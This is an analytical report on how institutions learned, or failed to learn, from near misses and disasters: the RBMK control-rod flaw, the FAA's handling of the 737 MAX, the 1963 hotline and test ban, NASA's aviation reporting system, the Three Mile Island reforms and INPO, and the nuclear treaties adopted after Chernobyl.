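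*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that the chief designer told other RBMK plants about the effect and said that design changes would follow. The changes had not been made by 1986, and many specialists apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, agrees that plans to upgrade the reactors existed but that the industry carried them out slowly or not at all. So secrecy is only part of the explanation. The designers knew about the flaw and had told the plants something about it, but the warning never reached the operators' documents, and nobody made the designers fix the rods in time.

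### The first 737 MAX crash

The crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, killed all 189 people on board in October 2018, and news of it spread through the aviation industry within hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still treated the crash as a warning about a risk it could manage while other 737 MAXs kept flying.

The cause was linked to MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines, which told pilots how to respond if the aircraft wrongly pushed its nose down. The directive did not name MCAS, an omission the House Transportation Committee examined in its final report on the aircraft.

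FlightGlobal reports that the FAA completed a risk analysis of the 737 MAX on 3 December 2018, which estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The second crash came 97 days later, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down and brought total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after that crash.

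The estimate looked less alarming in context, which helps explain how the regulator could leave the aircraft in service. The 15 crashes were predicted to occur over "the next few decades" (Koenig, 2019, *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*), and only a few hundred of the 4,800 aircraft were flying yet. Officials who expected Boeing to correct the software within months could regard the risk in the meantime as small. Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, told Congress that the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America.

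The estimate also relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If crashes happen only when crews fail to react, assuming a 10% failure rate instead of 1% would have raised the estimate from 15 crashes to about 150.

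The FAA did this analysis privately, and the public learned of it at a congressional hearing in December 2019 (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). Unlike the NRC, which after Davis-Besse had not told other utilities what operators should do, the FAA told pilots how to respond. It had the evidence and the legal power to ground the aircraft, but decided the instruction was enough.

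### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. Eight months later, on 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". Six weeks after that, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

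Both ideas were older than the crisis. Drafts of a hotline had existed since 1954, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* reports that in the months before the crisis both sides proposed better communications between leaders, but the Soviet Union would not separate its proposal from a much larger disarmament programme. After the crisis, the two governments signed a separate hotline agreement.

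Test ban talks that followed a 1958 initiative by President Eisenhower nearly succeeded in 1960, but the Soviet Union then shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended Eisenhower's chances of an agreement, according to Goodby, a former US diplomat. The Cuban missile crisis later gave the talks "a major impetus", according to History.com's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections on each other's territory, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

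Both agreements rate a 3 on the response scale because they bound the governments that signed them but had no separate body to enforce them. Both have lasted, and the two governments improved the hotline in 1971 and 1984. The hotline addressed a weakness that the crisis had exposed. The treaty, however, dealt with radioactive fallout from tests, as the National Security Archive (2003) points out, and did little to make another confrontation less likely. France and China refused to join it, and underground testing went on.

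Two things probably helped people see the Cuban missile crisis as a warning, though they could have seen it as proof that nuclear deterrence worked, since neither side attacked. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been through the danger themselves and could sign agreements, so the warning did not have to pass through layers of officials who might discount it. Both could also acknowledge slow communication as a cause without admitting fault.

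### How aviation collects its near misses

Most near misses happen to people with much less power. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what controllers meant by clearing them for the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

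The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating on 15 April 1976. The system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, describes it as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The FAA funds the system, but NASA runs it. Pilots have good reason not to confess their mistakes to the FAA, which can fine them and suspend their licences, whereas NASA can do neither.

Anyone can file a report, though most come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. The event need not have caused damage. In its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA invites people to report "actual or potential" safety problems, so someone could report a confusing chart before it leads to a mistake.

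People who report get two kinds of protection. First, a federal regulation reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* forbids the FAA to use the reports, or anything it derives from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes, which the programme does not cover. Second, if the FAA learns about a violation in some other way, it can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. To qualify for this second protection, the pilot must have sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been unintentional, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the pilot's first in five years.

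The second protection gives pilots a selfish reason to report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude does not know whether a controller noticed, so a prompt report is insurance in case one did.

NASA's analysts then read the reports and remove details that would identify the people involved. Together the analysts have flown more than 175,000 hours in over 90 types of aircraft, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Some of the staff have also studied fatigue, training and the design of controls. This background often lets them tell whether an error was one pilot's lapse or one that others are likely to repeat.

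If NASA finds a hazard, it alerts the regulators and companies that could act on it. NASA notes that these recipients "may take action", but the system's main limit is that NASA can't order anyone to redesign a chart or repair a runway light. The reports are also voluntary, so a rise in reports about some error may mean only that more people are reporting it.

The system rates only a 2 on the response scale because reporting is voluntary, but it has lasted half a century. Wiles writes in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that it receives about 100,000 reports a year. The article also describes a routine federal review in 2025 that made some pilots worry about cuts.

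### What turns a near miss into a lesson

The near misses at United and Davis-Besse failed to prevent later disasters for much the same reason: organisations that had learned of the danger did not warn others with the same problem. A body that collects reports from the whole industry can pass on such warnings, provided that people report to it. Immunity gives individuals who fear punishment a strong incentive to report. A legal duty to report is probably more reliable for companies, because an employee's immunity does not protect the firm's reputation or sales.

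Better reporting would have helped less at Chernobyl. The reactor's designers already had test results from two plants and knew that the control rods needed changing. The Soviet system lacked an independent regulator with the power to keep the reactors shut down until someone changed the rods.

The FAA had that kind of power over the 737 MAX, so a lack of institutions explains this case less well than the others. The agency required a remedy, but chose one that depended on startled pilots reacting correctly within seconds. If the FAA had published its estimate in December 2018, airlines, pilots' unions and foreign regulators could have questioned that assumption before the second crash.

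## How Three Mile Island changed the operation of reactors

Eighteen months after operators at Davis-Besse closed off a stuck valve in time, the same kind of failure melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released very little radiation, but it changed how utilities run every reactor in the United States. The NRC imposed new rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry founded its own inspection body. The rules and the inspection body were still in place in late 2026, although the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook under a presidential order.

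### The accident and the evacuation

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of Unit 2, one of two reactors at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The valve then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed.

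No instrument showed how much water covered the core. Like their colleagues at Davis-Besse, the operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, which was high. They cut back the emergency cooling water to avoid filling the pressuriser completely, and they turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water in the reactor fell below the top of the core, which overheated and partly melted.

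The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. At the time, nobody could tell them this with authority. A vice president of Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, said the accident was not serious, and a company spokesman ruled out a meltdown. The NRC then said that a meltdown was possible. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Many later said they left because of the conflicting information.

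The accident caused more alarm because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company that covers it up, had opened 12 days earlier. In polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected, about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants before the accident and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% took each side. Support recovered within a few months, then fell again.

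### What the Kemeny Commission blamed

President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it reported that equipment had failed but that the main problems lay with people and organisations, including the utility, the reactor's supplier and the NRC.

Training was one of the worst of these problems. Kemeny's account, reprinted in MIT Technology Review, describes a witness who ran training for a manufacturer and was proud of having improved it. His most important improvement was to stop engineers from teaching operators, because engineers "can't talk so that people can understand them". Operators trained this way might know which steps to follow but not why, and so might not know what to do when the instruments contradicted each other.

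The commission's finding that poor training and management were mainly to blame shaped the reforms, because these problems could exist at any plant. If it had mainly blamed the valve, the obvious remedy would have been a better valve, and utilities with other suppliers could have ignored the accident.

According to *Three Mile Island*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the NRC had known for some time about many of the deficiencies identified after the accident. Given its approach to licensing and reactor design, it had not considered most of them important. The auditors had themselves reported many of the same problems before the accident. Some of the remedies also existed already, as the double hull did before the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In 1977, for example, Congress had authorised a programme of inspectors based at nuclear plants, which the NRC expanded after the accident.

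The commission proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five-member structure and gave the chairman more power.

### The regulator's new rules

The NRC already licensed every commercial reactor, so it could impose most of its new requirements without waiting for Congress. Many of the rules addressed specific failures in the accident. Utilities had to revise operator training and staffing, improve the instruments and controls that had misled the operators, and upgrade equipment, including relief valves and the backup pumps that feed the steam generators.

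The accident also changed emergency planning. Plants now have to notify the NRC immediately of significant events, and the agency staffs an operations centre around the clock. Utilities test their emergency plans several times a year, and state and local agencies take part in drills with the NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. These drills give officials practice in agreeing on what to tell the public.

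At least two NRC inspectors live near each plant and work only there. The agency also began publishing regular assessments of each utility's performance and moved its enforcement staff into a separate office. Utilities set up programmes to collect and share operating experience, the step that had failed after Davis-Besse.

### Why a voluntary inspection body had power

The Kemeny Commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry, judged its oversight effective even though membership is voluntary and INPO's budget comes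 from the companies it inspects.

INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for a single inspection. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, engineering and how the plant dealt with its mistakes. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which government agencies often can't afford, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

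INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, usually in November, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites got a 1, and at the conference dinner INPO congratulated only those sites.

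At the meeting, the people who could pay to fix safety problems learned about them. The warning about Davis-Besse had stalled among colleagues at the reactor's supplier. But under INPO's system, a chief executive heard about a plant's problems in front of 25 others, some of whom might offer to lend staff to fix them.

Insurance added a financial penalty for lower grades. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly. Its staff could look at INPO's grades, and it charged lower premiums to plants with top grades. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover.

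INPO first showed its full strength at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, inadequate and followed up with more inspections and letters. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

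The Peach Bottom case also shows that INPO depended on the NRC. INPO embarrassed the company's managers, but the NRC ordered the shutdown. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but not replace it.

Utilities accepted a body as intrusive as INPO because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public and regulators against all the others, yet each company could save money by neglecting safety. Rees's history of the industry's transformation, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk. Officials told Rees that each company had behaved like an island before 1979. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also attributes the industry's support for INPO to the recognition that any one utility's actions affect all of them.

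INPO showed a plant's assessment only to chief executives and site managers, and it removed the plant's name before sharing lessons with others. It did tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. Confidentiality probably made employees more candid, as it does in aviation's reporting system, but it meant that people who lived near a plant could not see its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

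The arrangement may also be hard to copy in other industries. Nuclear operators in other countries created a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after Chernobyl. But the oil spill commission pointed out that US nuclear utilities ran a small number of fixed sites with a few well-known designs, while oil companies drilled in many places with technology they wanted to hide from competitors. Oil companies might refuse to let a rival's engineers inspect that technology.

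### What improved

US plants have run more safely and reliably since the 1980s. According to the oil spill commission, by 2011 the industry had improved plants' efficiency, had significantly fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and had cut collective radiation accident rates to about a sixth of their 1980s level. Meltdowns are too rare to show whether a reform has worked, but emergency shutdowns happen often enough to count, and each one means that a problem was serious enough to trigger the reactor's protection system.

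The reforms' share of the improvement is harder to measure, because every US reactor came under the new rules and INPO at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Operators would have gained experience anyway, and utilities also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is off. The commission credited INPO only "in part". The NRC, judging its own work, goes further and says its reforms have reduced the risk to the public.

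Some of the costs are easier to see. Workers did not finish removing the damaged fuel from Unit 2 until January 1990. Utilities funded INPO's $99 million budget in 2010, each paying according to how many reactors it owned. The most disputed cost is the effect of the new rules on reactors that were still under construction, and on those that utilities never built.

### Whether the accident ended reactor building

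Many people believe that Three Mile Island stopped the growth of nuclear power in the United States. The oil spill commission wrote that the reaction to the accident had kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades.

The timing does not fit that account well. In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) note that utilities placed their last order in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

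Utilities had planned those reactors when the country's electricity use was growing by about 7% a year. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth fell to about 3%. Utilities normally keep 15% to 20% more generating capacity than they need to meet peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, which was especially hard on plants that take years to build before they earn anything. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, so investors increasingly bore the risk of cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to customers.

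France, Germany and Britain had no similar accident, so they offer a rough comparison. Reactor costs rose and projects ran late there too.

Koomey and Hultman accept that the new rules raised costs and delayed some plants. The fastest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build, but construction times rose sharply for those begun in 1973 and 1974. These later reactors may have been far enough along when the accident happened in 1979 to be expensive to change. Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive, because slower growth in demand also gave utilities a reason to delay.

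Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided about 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions and 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 US nuclear plants by 2000. But utilities were abandoning that goal before 1979, so most of these losses can't be attributed to the accident unless construction would have recovered without it.

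Reactor orders began to decline before the accident, but the accident may still have made a recovery less likely. The order figures can't show whether utilities would have started ordering again in the 1990s if the public had trusted them more. Three Mile Island probably worsened a decline that had other causes.

Critics also argue that the response was excessive for an accident that gave people a smaller dose of radiation than a chest X-ray. If stricter rules make nuclear power more expensive and utilities burn coal instead, air pollution may kill more people than the rules save. The objection is serious, and Koomey and Hultman concede that regulators may have gone too far in some cases. But they argue that some tightening was clearly justified, and that its cost was part of the cost of running reactors safely, which the industry had not been paying.

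The small dose is also a poor guide to how much reform was needed. Operators had uncovered a reactor core without realising it because of flaws in their training and instruments. Other plants shared those flaws, and the next such accident might have released far more radiation. The objection is stronger against changes to half-built reactors, which were costly and could delay a plant for years, than against better training and inspection, which probably also helped existing plants run with fewer interruptions.

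### What remains in late 2026

The response to Three Mile Island rates a 4 on the response scale because the NRC made binding rules and enforced them. INPO's standards were legally voluntary, but in practice no utility could ignore them. The reforms passed the ten-year test for persistence, and the NRC mostly added to them for more than four decades.

That changed on 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to issue final rules, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, has called the result "the most comprehensive redesign of our regulatory system in nearly 50 years", POWER Magazine reports.

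In October 2026, the NRC finalised the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The rule, which does not concern the lessons of 1979, lets companies support licence applications with test data from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements.

Other changes deal with subjects closer to those of the reforms that followed the accident. In mid-2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures that included changes to emergency preparedness and quality assurance, according to POWER Magazine. Nieh said in the NRC's announcement that the package would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Another proposal in September covered the licensing and oversight of existing and new plants, Newsroom America reported. The NRC also approved the largest revision of its main inspection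 programme since it began in 2000, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The Kemeny Commission wanted a stronger role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who review reactor safety for the NRC. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that narrows the committee's reviews to novel designs and other issues important to safety. The committee's chairman supports the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule's effect on safety depends heavily on who decides which issues are important, since before 1979 the NRC had dismissed many of the weaknesses that contributed to the accident.

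In March 2026 the NRC said it was on course to meet the November deadline, with 21 proposed rules due by July (Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026)). But by July, a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) showed that one final rule, on protecting radioactive material, was not due until the end of March 2027.

The NRC says it has adjusted its oversight to match the industry's safety performance. Decades of improvement are a reasonable argument for fewer inspections, especially at the best plants. But utilities improved under close supervision, so their record does not show how they would perform with less.

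INPO has changed less. Jeff Place, one of its executives, said in an interview that the executive orders of 2025 had not greatly changed its direction (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). According to the same interview, INPO had about 300 staff and 60 people on loan from the industry in January 2026. INPO also runs the accreditation of utilities' training programmes, which the NRC checks each year against its own training rule, so this part of the post-1979 system still combines private inspection with public law.

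New companies may pose a greater difficulty for INPO. Place said that INPO had had little contact with some developers of new reactors, particularly very small ones, and that it was negotiating confidentiality agreements with others that wanted to protect their designs. INPO had also not settled its role at reactors built under a Department of Energy pilot programme. Peer pressure worked on a small group of utilities whose chief executives met every year, and a start-up may have less reason to care what those executives think.

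The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, Unit 1, returned to service in 1985 and supplied electricity to more than 800,000 homes, according to Physics Today. It closed in September 2019, although its licence ran until 2034. Cheap natural gas was pushing many US reactors towards early retirement at the time. In 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres. The NRC has since approved the restart of another closed reactor, Palisades in Michigan, its first such approval for a plant already being decommissioned.

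## How Chernobyl produced treaties within months

Three Mile Island changed American rules but led to no international treaty. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping each other afterwards. Neither required anyone to make a reactor safer. Governments took eight years to agree on a treaty on reactor safety, and they would accept only one without penalties.

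### How the world found out

In April 1986 the operators of Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, tested whether a slowing turbine could power the plant's safety equipment until the diesel generators started. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, they had planned to run the reactor at 700 megawatts of heat, but shortly after midnight on 26 April its output fell to 30 megawatts or less. They broke several safety rules to raise it to 200. During the test they also withdrew most of the control rods and switched off some important safety systems. When the power began to surge, they dropped the rods back in, which probably made the surge worse because of the flaw that tests at Ignalina had revealed in 1983. Within seconds the power reached about 100 times its normal level, and an explosion lifted the reactor's 1,000-tonne cover.

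Twenty-eight people died of radiation sickness within three months, and two more died of other injuries. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and many more later. By 1996 doctors had found about 800 cases of thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. A conference that year estimated that radiation would eventually cause about 6,600 fatal cancers among 7.1 million residents of contaminated areas, about 870,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway.

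The Soviet government did not tell other countries about the accident, and they learned of it from the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Just before 7 a.m. on 28 April, the first employee to arrive set off a radiation alarm, Kyiv Post reports. Staff also found radioactive material on cars and in puddles, according to *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986). The managers had no technical sign of a leak at the plant, but they evacuated about 800 people as a precaution.

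Finland and other parts of Sweden soon reported high readings too, and weather analyses showed that the wind had carried the material from the east (Kyiv Post's *The discovery*). Under pressure from Sweden, the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. It claimed that this was the first accident at a Soviet power station, according to a news report that the Macau Daily Times reprinted. The claim was false, because there had been an accident at Leningrad in 1975.

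A full account came four months later, at a meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986) reports that the organisers needed a second room with closed-circuit television because so many people attended. The Soviet experts spoke openly about most of the reactor's design defects, although Fischer notes that they still tended to blame the operators more than the system they worked in. International advisers revised their conclusions in 1992, after learning more about the design.

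### From voluntary guidelines to treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) hosted the Vienna meeting. This UN-linked body promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its members had discussed a treaty on emergency assistance in the 1960s and given up. They returned to the subject after Three Mile Island, and the United States made a proposal in 1981. The members expected a treaty to take a long time, so they decided to write voluntary guidelines first, which negotiators could use later. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006).

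The IAEA responded quickly to Chernobyl. In early May its director general, Hans Blix, flew to Moscow and became the first foreigner to inspect the site, which he viewed from the air. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to have government experts draft two treaties. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The Board sent the texts to a special session of the IAEA's General Conference, which adopted them on 26 September.

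The treaties took effect quickly too, because each needed the consent of only three countries. The notification convention came into force on 27 October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987. Some 60 countries had signed the two conventions by the time Blix reported to the United Nations General Assembly, soon after the first came into force.

The hardest dispute was about nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which includes minutes of the experts' final session, shows that Greece, India, Iran and many others wanted countries to report any accident that could spread radiation abroad, whatever its source. Until the day before that session, the US delegate had instructions to oppose any direct or indirect mention of weapons. Iran's delegate had threatened to block the agreement.

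The chairman, a Dutch ambassador, settled the matter by adding a one-sentence article saying countries "may notify" others of accidents the treaty does not cover. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China indicated that they would voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons.

### What the two conventions require

The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. The country responsible must immediately tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must then pass on what it knows about the cause, the material released, the weather and any measures to protect people. Each country must also name a contact point that others can reach at any time. The convention covers both civilian and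 military reactors.

Some delegates criticised the text even as they accepted it. Italy's delegate objected to letting the country that had the accident judge whether it was serious enough to report, and declined to join the agreement on this point. The Swiss, Portuguese and Canadian delegates all raised the treaty's failure to say how much radiation counts as significant. Switzerland had proposed a simpler test, under which a country would have to warn others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own people. Under that test, the Soviet Union would have had to report Chernobyl as soon as it began evacuating people, without waiting to see where the wind carried the fallout.

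The convention also leaves out near misses. If operators close a stuck valve in time, as at Davis-Besse, nothing is released and there is no duty to report the incident, although it may be a valuable warning for other plants. A law journal note, *Chernobyl*, recommended amending the convention to cover such incidents.

Under the Convention on Assistance, a country that needs help can ask any other member or the IAEA. A country that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Most of the detailed rules remove reasons for refusing. The country that asks for help must give the foreign teams legal immunity and normally deal with claims for any damage they do, unless they do it deliberately. Argentina's delegate thought this unfair to a country already suffering from an accident. In 1987, Brazil became the first country to request help under the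 convention.

Neither treaty has penalties. A country can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but members may opt out of this procedure when they join. The Soviet Union arguably broke no international law by hiding the accident in 1986. A government that did the same now would be breaking the law, but the main consequence would still be damage to its reputation.

### Why governments agreed so quickly

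When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the IAEA already existed, and within two years a powerful member had proposed a treaty. But the accident had not harmed other countries, and governments had long treated nuclear plant safety as a domestic matter because power plants, unlike ships and aircraft, stay in one country. In 1986, radioactive fallout from Chernobyl spread across Europe and made that position hard to defend. At the experts' final session, the US delegate said that governments had not been ready for such treaties until the last few months.

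The fallout was also easy to trace. The wind direction indicated the Soviet Union, which identified the plant the same day. The experts did not need to know why the reactor had exploded, and they finished the treaties ten days before Soviet scientists explained the cause in Vienna. A treaty on reactor design or operator training would have had to wait for that explanation.

The IAEA saved time because both sides in the Cold War already belonged to it, and it already had lawyers, technical staff and the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. Governments therefore did not have to argue about who should host the talks or what the first draft should say. Nobody can show how long the talks would have taken without the IAEA. But having the IAEA as host was not enough to produce treaties quickly, since it also hosted the much slower talks on reactor safety.

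The two treaties required little of countries, which did not have to modify a reactor, accept inspectors or pay into a fund. Brazil's delegate welcomed the absence of any financial implications, and the US delegate was pleased that the treaties would not by themselves require more money for the IAEA.

Governments that wanted to keep building reactors also needed to reassure voters. Italy's delegate said his government would find it difficult to keep developing nuclear power without public support. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had other reasons to cooperate. His government had just been caught hiding an accident, and promising to warn others next time was an easy way to regain some trust. The promise also fit his policy of greater openness. He called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, and the Soviet delegate supported the compromise on weapons.

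### The slower treaty on reactor safety

Governments took much longer to agree on treaties that required more of them, such as those on compensating victims in other countries. In January 1989, treaties on who pays after a nuclear accident covered only about a third of the world's reactors and none in the Soviet Union. Negotiators agreed in 1988 on a protocol linking the two main treaties, but did not finish revising the rules until 2004.

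The Convention on Nuclear Safety also took a long time. Some experts had wanted a treaty with minimum safety standards since the 1960s, but most governments preferred voluntary standards. Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, proposed a convention at a conference in 1991. Experts then debated whether it should cover all nuclear facilities and radioactive waste, and limited it to civilian power plants on land. Governments adopted the convention in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after Chernobyl. A separate treaty on waste followed in 1997.

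Members of the safety convention must have laws and a regulator for nuclear power, provide enough money and trained staff, assess the safety of their plants and prepare for emergencies. Every three years, each country submits a report on how it is meeting these duties, and the other members question it at a meeting in Vienna. The drafters called this an "incentive convention" because it relies on countries' shared interest in safety instead of punishment. Norbert Pelzer, a nuclear lawyer who contributed to the volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, thought this mixture of binding duties and softer methods was the only kind of nuclear safety agreement governments would accept.

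IAEA lawyers writing in the same volume judged the reviews a success. Three times as many delegates came to the second meeting, in 2002, as to the first, and many countries began publishing their reports. By 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined. The lawyers reported that the 2005 meeting found every country present to be in compliance. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because governments that will soon be reviewed themselves have a reason to be lenient with one another. In 2011 Japan, a member, had the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl.

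The reviews resemble those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in the United States, but the convention has no regulator or insurer to back them up.

### Changes to reactors and their operators

Most of the work that made another Chernobyl less likely happened outside the treaties. By 1996, engineers had largely corrected the design faults that contributed to the accident, and experts at a conference that year thought the same sequence of events was no longer practically possible. They warned that work on other weaknesses was behind schedule because the countries concerned lacked money.

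Several Western governments paid for some of the improvements. Sweden was particularly interested in Ignalina, just across the Baltic Sea. Inspectors also examined Soviet reactors of other designs and found that the buildings around them had little protection against earthquakes. This led Bulgaria, Hungary, Slovakia and Armenia to strengthen some plants. After reunification, Germany decided to dismantle five older Soviet-designed reactors at Greifswald in the former East Germany.

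Plant managers founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its first meeting in Moscow in May 1989. WANO gave Soviet operators direct contact with colleagues in other countries, from whom they could learn about problems at similar plants. It is voluntary and has no power to close a plant.

Governments also made more use of a voluntary IAEA service, started in 1982, in which a team of foreign experts spends about three weeks reviewing how a plant operates. The number of these reviews rose from 6 in 1986 to 11 in 1989. By the end of 1995, all but three IAEA members with nuclear power plants had received at least one, according to Fischer. The teams can only give advice, but the IAEA writes to the government if a team finds glaring problems.

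### National decisions after Chernobyl

Countries reacted very differently to Chernobyl. Public opinion in Europe turned sharply against nuclear power, and a 1987 referendum led Italy to close all its nuclear plants, AI Impacts reports. France and Czechoslovakia continued their nuclear programmes, and France sold nuclear electricity to its neighbours, including Italy.

The countries that suffered most did not give up nuclear power. Russia and Ukraine kept building reactors, though more slowly, and Belarus was considering its first plant ten years after the accident. The severity of the damage therefore does not explain which countries closed their reactors. Public opposition seems to have mattered more where voters could decide the question directly, as in Italy, and where the country could import electricity.

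### Why Fukushima led to no new treaty

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off main and backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors overheated, hydrogen exploded and radioactive material escaped. Like Chernobyl, the accident received level 7, the highest rating on the international scale of nuclear events. The IAEA's members responded with an action plan that was not legally binding.

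Several of the conditions that produced treaties in 1986 were missing after the 2011 Fukushima accident, although it received the same severity rating as Chernobyl. The worst harm was in Japan, and treaties on notification and assistance already existed, so there was no similarly simple gap to fill. The obvious next step would have been binding design standards with outside enforcement, which governments had refused to accept even after Chernobyl.

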